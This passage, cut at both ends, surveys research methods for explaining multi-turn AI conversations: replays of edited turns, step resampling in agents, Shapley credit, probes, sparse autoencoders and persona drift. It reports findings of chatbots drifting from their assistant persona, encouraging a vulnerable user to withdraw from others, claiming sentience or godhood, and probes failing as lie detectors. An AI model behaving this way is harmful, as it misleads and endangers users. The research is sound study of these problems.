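Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that every claim of this kind should come with a control in which the history is unedited. One of their experiments shows that reruns can agree with one another and still fail to reproduce the original run. They saved a software test in 24 different states and restored five copies of each. When tools failed at random 20 per cent of the time, the copies agreed with one another in all 24 states but differed from the original run in 20 of them. The saved state did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so all five copies drew the same numbers, which differed from those in the original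 run. The experiment involved no language model, and the final result was the same in every run, so it doesn't tell us how often this problem would mislead anyone about a chat.

The result for neutralising all replies is less exposed to these problems because Li and colleagues ran that test on both successful and failed conversations, so lucky successes and unlucky failures should roughly cancel out. If the recorded conversations stopped at the first correct answer, as in the original design, they would contain slightly too many lucky successes, and the gain of 0.027 would be an underestimate. The case that earlier replies affect later ones is therefore fairly strong, but the number of failed conversations that one edit could have rescued is much less certain.

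### Direct and total effect

Turn Surgery replays the user's recorded messages no matter what the model now says. This may not matter much in the sharded tasks, because the simulated user has a fixed set of facts to reveal. In an ordinary chat, a different reply can change what the person writes next.

Let r be the recorded text of the assistant turn we want to edit, r′ its replacement and q* the user's recorded messages after that turn. Let Y be 1 if the outcome we want to explain occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The notation do(…) means that we set a piece of text ourselves, and E is the average over many runs. Then

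direct effect = E[Y | do(r), do(q*)] − E[Y | do(r′), do(q*)],

total effect = E[Y | do(r)] − E[Y | do(r′)].

In both cases, the model writes all its later replies again. The direct effect therefore includes any influence that passes through those replies and excludes only what passes through the user. For the total effect, the user also answers anew, in the unedited version as well as the edited one. (Li and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so that a helpful edit has a positive score.)

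In the flat conversation, Y is 1 if the letter gives 31 July. With the recorded U2, the invented probability is 0.95 with A1 and 0.85 without its date, so neutralising A1 gives a direct effect of

0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10.

Now suppose the user may answer anew. To keep the example simple, assume that this user always answers the original A1 with the recorded U2. After "Acknowledged.", they might work out 31 July for themselves, ask again or request a letter without mentioning a date. If the probability of 31 July in the letter falls to 0.30, the total effect is

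0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65.

The earlier figures show how this could happen. If the user arrived at 31 July on their own in 31 per cent of cases and otherwise asked for a letter without giving a date, the probability would be 0.31 × 0.85 + 0.69 × 0.05 ≈ 0.30. Most of A1's influence comes through its effect on what the user writes later, which a replay with fixed user messages misses.

The direct effect also depends on which user messages we hold fixed. If U2 had asked for the letter without mentioning a date, removing the date from A1 would have lowered the probability from 0.85 to 0.05, a direct effect of 0.80. The 0.10 therefore measures how much the model relies on A1 only when the user has already repeated the date. For the same reason, we shouldn't treat the remaining 0.55 as a fixed contribution from the user.

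A fixed message may also refer to something that nobody has said. After "Acknowledged.", the user's "Then I'll book the movers for 31 July" doesn't follow from the conversation, and the model may react to that as well as to the missing date. Huang and colleagues give a real example in which the assistant had supplied references for a text and the user replied that the second one wasn't working. Without the list, the model can't tell which reference the user means. They estimate that 36.4 per cent of user turns in their sample of real chats are self-contained, and for those the problem hardly arises. The problem is worst for corrections and follow-up questions, which are also the messages users would most likely have written differently if the assistant had said something else.

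Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the same difficulty for agents. If an agent's mistake has damaged a file, correcting the mistake in the transcript but leaving the file damaged creates a situation that could hardly have occurred. They say that measuring the total effect requires restarting from before the mistake or changing the history and the file together. In a conversation with a person, we would have to restart from A1 and let somebody respond to the new version, either a real participant or a simulated user whose reactions we have reason to trust.

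Small effects also take many replays to detect. By a standard calculation (80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level), distinguishing 0.95 from 0.85 takes about 140 replays of each version if we record only whether the letter gives 31 July. Distinguishing 0.95 from 0.30 takes fewer than ten, but each of those needs a user who hasn't seen the other version. If the model's operator provides token probabilities, they can considerably reduce the number of replays needed to measure the direct effect, but they don't help with the variation between people.

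### What to put in place of the turn

The comparison also depends on what replaces the original reply. The table shows four options for A1.

| Edit | What A1 becomes | What the comparison measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | The effect of having the turn there at all | Two user turns in a row, which is unusual in a chat |
| Neutralise | "Acknowledged." | The effect of the turn's content | Useful content disappears along with the harmful content |
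| Correct | A question about what the lease says | The effect of the mistake | Somebody has to know what a good reply would have been |
| Resample | A new reply to U1 from the same model | The effect of chance in that turn | The new reply may contain the same mistake |

The user probably wants to know what would have happened if the assistant hadn't assumed a rule, and correcting A1 comes closest to answering that. But this edit also fits worst with fixed user messages. If A1 asks about the lease and U2 still says "Then I'll book the movers for 31 July", the user seems to have ignored the question and chosen a date independently. The model may well put that date in the letter, which would make the direct effect of the mistake look small.

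Resampling produces a conversation that could really have happened, because the model writes the replacement itself. But it can understate the effect of a mistake the model makes habitually. In the earlier example, the model states its rule with probability 0.6 and otherwise asks about the lease. Suppose asking would lower the probability of 31 July by 0.65. Resampling A1 would then lower it by only 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26 on average, because the model would state the rule again 60% of the time. If the model always stated the rule, resampling would show no effect, even though the date in the letter depends entirely on the rule.

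Some experiments keep the words the same but change who appears to have written them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which models saw the same wrong claim either as their own earlier thought or as text from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from elsewhere. This kind of edit could show whether the model keeps to 31 July partly because the date appears under its own name. None of the edits in the table can separate that effect from the effect of the date itself.

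### Replaying the steps of an agent

Most methods for replaying a recorded run come from work on agents, where developers want to know which step caused a task to fail. The program can usually call a tool again with a changed request and get a response to it. These methods can therefore often let everything after the edit change, which brings them closer than Turn Surgery to measuring a total effect.

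*Causal Agent Replay* uses resampling as its basic test. Resampling holds all actions before a step fixed, lets the model choose that step again, and runs the task forward many times to estimate how often the task still fails. Other operations force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from that step on.

Resampling one step also resamples every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear important just because the decisive step comes after it and changes too. *Causal Agent Replay* deals with this by taking the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero as the point of commitment. If an agent decides to issue an improper refund and then issues it, resampling the decision may prevent the refund, while resampling the later steps comes too late. The rule is sensible, but its result can depend on the number of runs. With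 enough runs, a late step with a tiny effect would also become distinguishable from zero and replace the decisive step as the point of commitment.

The method has so far been shown to work only on artificial examples with a known answer. In one, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when resampled. Resampling both steps lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3² = 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Shapley values split this effect almost equally between the two steps, at 0.44 and 0.45, while the single-step effects added up to more than the total.

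Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, correct steps instead of resampling them. They give a language model the failed run and have it propose three small corrections for each step. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent. However, on three of the four tests they predicted the outcome of the corrected run instead of carrying it out. Accepting any one of three corrections also makes lucky successes more likely. A correction that works shows that the step was a good place to fix the problem, but the problem may have begun elsewhere. For example, someone could repair the letter to the landlord by editing A2 alone.

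Ma, Zhang and colleagues (*DoVer*, 2025) hypothesize what went wrong in a failed attempt, edit the instruction or plan where they suspect the error occurred, and run the system again. This turned 18 to 28 per cent of failed attempts into successes on two sets of general tasks and 49 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. The tests supported or refuted 30 to 60 per cent of the hypotheses and left the others undecided.

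Ma and colleagues also question whether it always makes sense to look for "the step that caused the failure". They re-examined 29 failed runs in which human annotators had named a single decisive step, and considered the label uncertain in 14. Often the agent had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. They also found that several edits could each repair the same failure, which fits the results of Turn Surgery, where many conversations had more than one helpful edit. An explanation of such a failure should list the alternatives instead of picking one.

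### Dividing the credit among utterances

When several turns contribute to an outcome, Shapley values offer a way to divide the effect among them, as they do for the parts of a single input. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOIR*, apply them to role-played negotiations and similar conversations, in which each speaker has a private goal. The players in the calculation are the n utterances of one speaker. For a subset S of them, the value is

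v(S) = E[U(τ′)],

where τ′ is a conversation that continues from a history containing only the utterances in S and the partner's replies to them, and U scores how well that conversation goes. A simulated partner answers anew in each continuation.

Feng and colleagues try at most 200 subsets, with two continuations for each, and estimate the Shapley values by a weighted regression. The weight of a subset is

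(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With six utterances, a subset of one gets a weight of 0.167 and a subset of three gets 0.028. The method thus concentrates on histories that contain almost nothing or almost everything, which are the most informative about what a single utterance adds.

Feng and colleagues use the scores as rewards to train a small model. On the hardest scenarios, with GPT-4o as its partner, the model averaged 7.18 out of 10 for achieving its goal, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o and 6.68 for a model trained with rewards from a language model asked to distribute the credit. This suggests that the scores contain useful information about which utterances help, but it is only indirect evidence that any particular score is right.

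The method has two limitations for explaining a recorded conversation. First, it removes the partner's reply together with the utterance, so the score reflects both. In the flat conversation, leaving out A1 would also remove U2 and its "31 July". Second, it scores an utterance by how well conversations tend to go after it, because Feng and colleagues want to reward good strategy even when the actual conversation turned out badly. A sensible offer that the other side happened to reject can therefore earn a high score. This is useful for training, but explaining why a particular negotiation failed requires measuring the utterance's effect on the actual outcome.

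## How the model's internal representations change between turns

Replays can show that A1 changed the letter to the landlord, but they don't show what changed inside the model between A1 and the letter. To study this, researchers record the model's activations while it reads the transcript. A model processes text in a series of layers, and its activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces, one list per token. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, each list contains 3,584 numbers.

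The model's internal representations are harder to interpret in a conversation than in a single short prompt, because there are many more of them and a pattern that means one thing at the start of a chat may mean another later.

### Reading the activations behind one output

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. They collect activations x for examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·x + b is high for one label and low for the other. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. A probe could show whether the model's activations for the rule in A1 resemble its activations for true statements. A high score means this information is present in the activations, but the model may not have used it.

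A probe can only find properties for which researchers have labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that finds properties without labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M,

where the d's are the features' directions and nearly all of the strengths z are zero. A language model then reads the texts in which a feature was strongest and writes a short description of it. For one output, the result is a list of what the model was representing at each token, as far as the descriptions are right.

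An attribution graph links these active features to one another and to the possible next tokens. Each link estimates how much one feature raised or lowered another feature or a token. For the "31" in the letter, a graph might link a date feature active in A1 to a deadline feature, and the deadline feature to the token "31". Input attribution would score only the text of A1, without the steps in between. The links are estimates because they are calculated by assuming that effects grow in proportion to small changes in the activations.

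### One set of features for each turn

An attribution graph for a conversation with N tokens, L layers and k active features per token has about N × L × k nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of a conversation with 10 turns and only 250 tokens. With four layers and 128 active features per token, its graph would have 250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000 nodes, far too many for a person to inspect.

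Their solution is to describe each turn with a single set of features. They average the activations over the tokens in a turn T,

x̄ = (1/|T|) Σ xₜ,

and train the sparse autoencoder to reconstruct x̄. The average has as many numbers as the activation of a single token, so the autoencoder itself doesn't need to change. The same conversation now gives 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120 nodes.

Averaging keeps properties that many tokens share and weakens those found in only a few. Suppose the letter has 150 tokens. A direction for formal language has a strength of 1 at every token, and a direction for the number 31 has a strength of 15 at one token and 0 at all others. After averaging, the formality direction still has a strength of 1, but the strength of the number direction drops to 0.1. Der and colleagues compare this to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes in a signal and removes fast ones. Turn-averaged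 features could therefore help explain why the letter is formal but are a poor choice for explaining its date.

The reconstruction errors show how much detail disappears. Der and colleagues use a scale on which 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is the error from guessing zero for every number. The turn-averaged autoencoder had an error of 0.097 on turn averages and 1.799 on single tokens, the latter worse than guessing zero. An ordinary per-token autoencoder had an error of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on turn averages. They also trained a nested version, in which half of the features must reconstruct the average and all of them together must reconstruct the tokens. It did almost as well as each specialised version, with errors of 0.116 on turn averages and 0.167 on single tokens.

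### Broad descriptions and identifying details

Der and colleagues compared the feature descriptions on 2,000 held-out assistant turns. To describe a whole turn with per-token features, they ranked the features by their strongest activation at any token ("max") or by the sum of their activations over all tokens ("sum").

One test measured discrimination by giving a language model a list of feature descriptions and having it pick which of ten candidate turns the list belonged to. The others measured coverage, meaning how much of a 24-part summary of the turn the descriptions captured. In one, a language model judged which of two lists covered the summary better. In another, a program compared embeddings of the descriptions and the summary.

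| | Correct turn picked from ten | Average share of coverage comparisons won | Embedding similarity to the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 0.663 |
| Per-token, max | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.617 |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 0.647 |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 0.658 |
| Nested, max | 57.3% | 3.4% | 0.640 |

Per-token features were best at identifying a turn, because they often pick out rare words in it, while turn-averaged features were best at describing it. However, the coverage tests favor turn-averaged features, because most parts of the summary concern general properties such as tone, structure and intended audience. The model that wrote the summaries also had instructions not to quote or paraphrase the text, so a list that mentioned the date in the letter would get little credit for it.

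The judge's preferences also depended on the set-up. When the researchers supplied the start of the judge's answer, turn-averaged features won 49.1 per cent of comparisons, no better than chance. In three other set-ups, they won between 62.7 and 83.1 per cent. Turn-averaged features also ranked first on the embedding measure, which uses no judge, but only slightly above the nested features, which the judge rated much lower.

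In one example, a model answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged features included one for "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the per-token features covered only digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues conclude that averaging captured that the answer was wrong. The feature may instead respond to any answer to such a puzzle. If the models in the training data nearly always get these puzzles wrong, the examples would lead to the same description. Testing the feature on correct answers would show which explanation is right.

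### Testing the links between turns

In a turn-level attribution graph, each node is a feature of one turn at one layer. The link from feature A to feature B in a later layer has the weight

W = (1/|T_A|) Σ αₜ(d_A · gₜ),

where the sum runs over the tokens of A's turn, αₜ is the strength of A at token t, d_A is its direction, and gₜ measures how B would respond to a small change in the activation at t. With turn-averaged features, αₜ is the same for every token in the turn.

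Der and colleagues first checked whether these graphs could identify the relevant part of a system prompt. They wrote a prompt with 12 instructions and asked eight questions, each related to one of them. For every question, the relevant instruction's share of the attribution was higher than it was for a neutral question, by between 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points. Per-token features gave nearly the same results, so the test supports the graphs in general but doesn't show that averaging helps.

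They then tested individual links on 300 real conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns. For each type of autoencoder, they took the 40 strongest links in every graph, added a fixed amount of the source feature at each token of its turn, and measured the change in the target feature. Across the 36,000 interventions, the target feature nearly always changed in the predicted direction. The predicted sizes of the changes were less accurate. They correlated less strongly with the observed changes for turn-averaged features than for the other two types, and the correlation fell as conversations got longer.

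Der and colleagues attribute the fall to the proportionality assumption, which ignores combined effects that build up over a longer text. Part of the fall may also come from the test itself. The weight W depends on the source feature's strength and is averaged over its turn, but the intervention adds the same amount at every token, regardless of the feature's strength or the turn's length. The two would therefore not match perfectly even if the model were exactly proportional, and longer conversations may contain turns of more varied length. Six turns are only three exchanges, so we know little about how accurate the links are in a long chat. The test also measured changes in other features, not in the model's replies.

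The longest example is a conversation of 14 turns that ended in repetitive, meaningless text. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million links. Automatic pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 links, from which the researchers selected a small, readable graph by hand. This graph connected the last reply to plausibly related features of earlier turns, whereas the per-token features led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". But the researchers may have favoured links that made a sensible story, so the example illustrates the method without testing it.

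### A factuality probe that reverses

Averaging makes the graph smaller, but comparing turns still requires a feature to mean the same thing in each. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for linear probes, mostly on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

Researchers wrote yes/no questions with known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" For each question, they gave the model one transcript in which the assistant answers "Yes" and one in which it answers "No", and recorded the model's activations at the answer. They then trained a probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it wouldn't have given.

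To summarise the results, they compute a margin over all questions q,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one. If "No" scores 3 for the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are the other way round, it adds −5. A negative margin means that the probe rates the false answers as more factual overall.

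Lampinen and colleagues trained the first probe on questions with no conversation before them. They then tested it on new questions that followed a short conversation, in which the user says that today is "opposite day", asks for the opposite of every real answer, and goes through two examples with the model. After these three exchanges, the margin was negative. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed. The model mostly followed the user's request, and its accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent. The probe may therefore have measured which answer the assistant was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

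To make the probe more reliable, the researchers added opposite-day examples to its training data so that it would identify the factual answer in both settings. They then replayed two existing conversations, one in which a model discusses whether it is conscious and another in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After both conversations, the margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic.

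The model's own answers changed in much the same way. Its accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent to zero on the chakra questions and from 86.4 to 36.4 per cent on the consciousness questions, but only to 95.0 per cent on general ones. The chakra result is clearer, because people disagree about the factual answers to some questions about consciousness. It also counts against using such a probe as a lie detector, because the probe rated false answers as factual on the topic where the model had started to give them.

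### When the reversal happens

Gemma hadn't written its side of either conversation. To see whether this mattered, Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma live, keeping as closely as possible to the original user's messages. The reversal was similar. At least for this effect, a transcript with the assistant's marker seems to produce much the same result whoever wrote it. This is useful for replays, which often insert text into the assistant's turns.

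How the transcript presents the material matters more. In another test, a user asked for a science-fiction story and the assistant supplied one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the representations. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

The changes can also reverse. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's scores switched with the side the model was on. In the chakra conversation, the margin moved partway back after one more exchange, in which the user asked for a review and the assistant criticised its earlier replies. That exchange also lowered the margin for general questions, although the model still answered about 95 per cent of them correctly. Lampinen and colleagues had not expected this drop and can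 only guess at the reason.

The 12B version of Gemma reversed somewhat less strongly than the 27B version, and the 4B version changed little. Qwen3 14B reversed in the opposite-day conversation, but it answered the questions for the other conversations too unreliably to be worth testing on them.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Instead of the factuality probe's direction, they used one fitted to the activations just before the answer to predict whether it would be "Yes". Adding this direction made "Yes" more likely when there was no prior conversation, and it worked about as intended after the consciousness conversation, but it made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation. A developer who tested the direction on single prompts and the consciousness conversation could therefore still get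 the opposite of the intended effect in another conversation.

These results come from a few conversations, most of them unusual, and Lampinen and colleagues didn't establish how the changes happen. Asking the test question may itself change the representation. The experiments show that a probe can reverse during a conversation, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary chats.

### What a probe tested on single prompts can show

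Suppose we use a factuality probe on the flat conversation. After U2, we ask whether notice counts from the first of next month, and "Yes" gets a high score. The score may be high because the model represents the rule as true, or because the assistant in the conversation has already stated the rule and so would say "Yes". If "Yes" had scored low on the same question before U1, we would know that something in the conversation changed the representation, but not which explanation is right.

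Lampinen and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. They think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, while its knowledge doesn't fundamentally change. The argument between two copies supports this, since it is hard to see how a model could lose a piece of knowledge and recover it with every change of speaker. It also fits that the conversations had a stronger effect than the stories. Even if they are right, the probe is no more useful, because a probe that follows the role will still rate the role's false statements as factual.

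We can check whether a probe still works during a chat by inserting a few questions with known answers, but those questions have to be about the topic of the conversation. Lampinen's results show that general questions aren't enough. At the end of the chakra conversation, the probe would have classified general science answers correctly and still have been wrong about chakras. The topic of the conversation is also where we are least likely to have reliable answers to check against.

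Researchers can also train a new probe on activations from later turns and compare it with the old one. If the new probe works on questions it wasn't trained on and the old one doesn't, the information is still there but in a different form. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models trained to adopt personas with the beliefs of a particular era. The original probe measured a smaller shift than one retrained on each new model. The original probe may have missed part of a real change, or the retrained one may have learned to recognise the topic instead of truth. The second explanation is less likely because the directions for topic and truth were almost perpendicular. Training caused the changes in these models, but the same method could compare two turns of a chat.

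*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) trained a separate classifier on each turn of a discussion to find the direction that represents agreement. The direction changed gradually, so it was most similar between neighbouring turns, and it changed less as the conversation went on. A classifier trained on the first turn would therefore be less accurate on later turns but still somewhat useful. The paper's main analysis uses a single direction fitted to all turns. Some turns had only a few examples of disagreement (the minimum was five), so their directions may be imprecise.

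### Autoencoders and earlier text

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that their standard training objective implicitly treats the features at different tokens as independent of one another:

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T),

where zₜ stands for all the feature strengths at token t. Real activations are very different. In the models they studied, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in a token's activation. Activations also became more complex further into a text, while the objective assumes that about the same number of features is enough everywhere. An autoencoder that describes the first turns well could therefore miss more in later ones.

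Lubana and colleagues instead divide each activation into a part that earlier activations predict and a part that is new. In chats, the predictable part separated user tokens from assistant tokens and changed smoothly from one token to the next, while ordinary features changed abruptly. This suggests that the predictable part carries information that helps explain how a conversation develops. But they used only the first 350 tokens of each chat, and most of these excerpts contained a single turn, or at most four. The results don't show whether the method could track a change over dozens of turns.

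### Structure that stays stable

In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) found more stable representations. They gave three small models 30 personas through system prompts and recorded 600 conversations per model, each with 15 assistant turns. They pooled all the turns to derive ten directions that help distinguish the personas. The share of the activations lying along these directions changed by at most 0.7 percentage points over the conversation.

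The personas nevertheless became harder to tell apart in two of the three models. Sun and colleagues measured this with AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Between the first and the fifteenth assistant turn, AUC fell from 0.942 to 0.871 for Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 for Mistral, but stayed at about 0.643 for Qwen. They had decided in advance to count a change of more than 0.03 as a failure of stability, and they report both declines as failures.

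These findings don't contradict Lampinen's. The system prompt assigned the same persona throughout, so there was no reason for its representation to reverse. Sun and colleagues also fitted the directions to all the turns, so these directions are more likely to suit every turn than directions fitted only at the start. The study shows that some directions can remain useful for 15 replies when the property they represent doesn't change.

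A common shortcut for comparing turns is cosine similarity, which measures whether two activations point in roughly the same direction. For Llama, identifying personas by cosine similarity gave an AUC of 0.771, while a linear probe on the same activations reached 0.972. Two turns can therefore have similar activations overall and still differ clearly in the property we want to explain.

### Drift away from the assistant persona

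Some changes during a conversation involve the model's general behavior. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to play 275 roles, such as reviewer, poet and ghost, and averaged the activations of their replies. They subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's normal replies to get a direction, which they called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its usual helpful persona.

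One study measured how far three models' internal representations moved from their usual persona in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with three other language models playing the user. The tested models stayed close to that persona when they helped with programming or writing. They moved much further from it when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

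Moving away from the usual assistant persona made harmful replies more likely. In one experiment, a model answered a harmless question in one of the roles and then received a harmful request. The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model. But position alone does not determine behaviour, since the demon role gave more harmful replies than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the assistant persona.

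To test whether the position itself matters, Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move. Whenever the position ⟨h, v⟩ of an activation h along the axis v fell below a threshold τ, they raised it to τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

With a threshold of 5, for example, a position of 3 becomes 5 and a position of 7 stays the same. In a test with prompts that assign the model a harmful role, raising low positions in this way reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The researchers also replayed a few conversations that had gone badly, using the same user messages. In two of them, the unmodified model had encouraged an emotionally vulnerable user to withdraw from other people, while the modified model suggested seeking contact with others. These replays are stronger evidence than the correlation because the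 researchers changed the activations directly. But like a direct effect, they don't account for how the user would have responded to the modified replies.

In another analysis, Lu and colleagues conclude that the position of the model's reply depends mostly on the user's latest message. Embeddings of the user's messages predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next reply, depending on the model, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous one. If each message moved the model a certain distance from its previous position, as the word "drift" suggests, the messages should predict the movement better than that.

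On this reading, the model moves away from its usual persona over a conversation largely because the user's messages change. The user may be responding to what the model wrote earlier, as in U2 of the flat conversation. The simulated users were also language models, so real people might have reacted differently to the same replies.

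## Explaining the person's side of the conversation

The user's message "Then I'll book the movers for 31 July" responds to A1, so what the model wrote explains part of it. The rest of the explanation concerns the person. One user might choose that date because they believe the rule about notice. Another might have already planned to move at the end of July and only want the assistant to confirm it. Both could send the same message, but A1 would have misled only the first. The user also decides when to end the conversation, and the transcript doesn't show why.

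### What the transcript leaves out about the user

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (another Li group), had people solve a board-game puzzle with a chat assistant and then similar puzzles alone. One of the games was Othello, in which the player with more discs on the 64 squares wins. Participant P4 ended the chat with "thanks", but in the questionnaire afterwards described the assistant as not helpful and said they had wanted to know the best move and a general strategy. P4 had lost the assisted puzzle with 19 discs but averaged 36 in the two puzzles without help, which tied for the best result in the study. Someone reading only the transcript would not learn about the dissatisfaction or the later success.

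To find out whether a conversation changed what someone believes or can do, we also need a measurement from before it began. In this study, the assistant appeared only after participants had made one move alone and rated their confidence in it. A normal chat has no such record, so we don't know what the user in the flat conversation thought about notice periods before writing U1.

The interface can also be a reason for a message. Participants in the Othello study had to send at least five messages, and the screen displayed this requirement, so someone may have written a fifth message just to meet it. People may also rephrase a question if the reply takes too long. One participant, P1, wrote "where?!" and then "now?" four times. The whole chat lasted 68 seconds, so P1 probably hardly read the assistant's reasons. P1 narrowly won that puzzle with 33 discs, then averaged 24 when playing alone.

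Researchers have four main ways to get evidence about users, which differ in who writes the user's messages and what the researchers change.

| Source | Who writes the user's messages | What researchers change | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded chat logs | Real people | Nothing | Which messages tend to follow which |
| Randomised trials | Real people | The assistant's behaviour | Its average effect on people |
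| Simulated users | A language model | Usually the assistant | Its effect on people, if the simulation reacts as they would |
| Edited real messages | Real people, then an editor | One user message | The message's effect on the assistant's reply |

### Coded chat logs

Researchers code a chat log by labelling its messages from a fixed list of categories and looking for patterns in the labels. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) did this for 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A language model applied 28 codes, including one for users expressing romantic interest and one for chatbots claiming to be sentient. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority of three human raters 77.9 per cent of the time.

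When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be the ones who write and receive them. Moore and colleagues mention both possibilities, and we can't determine from the logs which is right.

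All 19 participants had reported harm, so the study can't show how often the same chatbot messages leave other people unaffected. For some participants, journalists had investigated and confirmed the events described in the chats. Explaining a user's behaviour often requires this kind of outside evidence.

Researchers can also use logs to estimate what would have happened if someone had written something else. *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) tries this with conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. An algorithm infers from the logs which strategies of the two speakers influence each other, and a second model generates alternative conversations. In one example, the method predicts that a different appeal would have raised the donation from 5 cents to a dollar, but no new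 person received that appeal.

### Trials that vary the assistant

A randomised trial randomly assigns each person to a version of an assistant. For the conversation about the flat, we could give half the users an assistant that states the rule about notice and the other half one that asks what the lease says, then count how many in each group book movers for 31 July. The difference is a total effect because the users can respond freely.

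The trial's result is also an average. In the earlier example, stating the rule instead of asking about the lease raised one user's probability of booking by 0.65 and the more cautious user's by only 0.05. If users were split evenly between the two kinds, the trial would find an average difference of 0.35. To explain why a particular person booked, we would still need to know which kind they are.

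*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, reports such a comparison from a field experiment in high-school mathematics. Unrestricted access to a language model improved students' performance while they had it but worsened their later work without it. An assistant designed to leave more of the thinking to the students avoided much of this harm. Since both versions could help with the same exercises, the difference in later performance suggests that how an assistant helps matters, as well as whether students have one.

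Comparing people who have an assistant with people who don't measures only the assistant's average effect. In the Othello study, 111 participants with an assistant finished the first puzzle with 27.3 discs on average, while 100 without one finished with 21.5. In the later puzzles, which everyone solved alone, the group that had started with an assistant averaged only 0.25 more discs per game (95 per cent confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09). An average difference can be near zero even if the assistant helped some people and harmed others, and it doesn't show which of the assistant's replies mattered.

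Another problem with trials over many turns is that people can leave. If an assistant that states doubtful rules drives away sceptical users, those who remain after five exchanges will look unusually trusting. Comparing only the people who stayed would confuse the assistant's effect on beliefs with its effect on who stays. Researchers therefore have to follow up everyone they assigned to a version, including those who left after one reply.

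### Thinking aloud and asking for the answer

Li and colleagues studied which ways of using an assistant are associated with good performance afterwards. They gave the assistant, GPT-5.5, an image of the board and the best next move, so that differences between conversations would depend less on the quality of its advice. Three language models then labeled every participant message. The labels included thinking aloud, where participants gave some of their own reasoning ("If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three"), and solution requests ("What should I do now?").

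In a first study with 139 participants and the game Connect Four, those who later did well alone had thought aloud more often. The Othello study tested whether this held for another game. The share of messages in which participants thought aloud correlated with their results when they later worked alone (+0.36), but hardly at all with their result in the assisted puzzle (−0.05). Solution requests correlated positively with the assisted result (+0.38) and negatively with the later results (−0.22).

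One conversation suggests how thinking aloud might help. P2 wrote that White could not take a certain corner. The assistant explained that White could take it along a diagonal, and P2 replied that they hadn't realised diagonals counted. If P2 had only asked for the next move, the assistant would not have seen the misunderstanding and corrected it.

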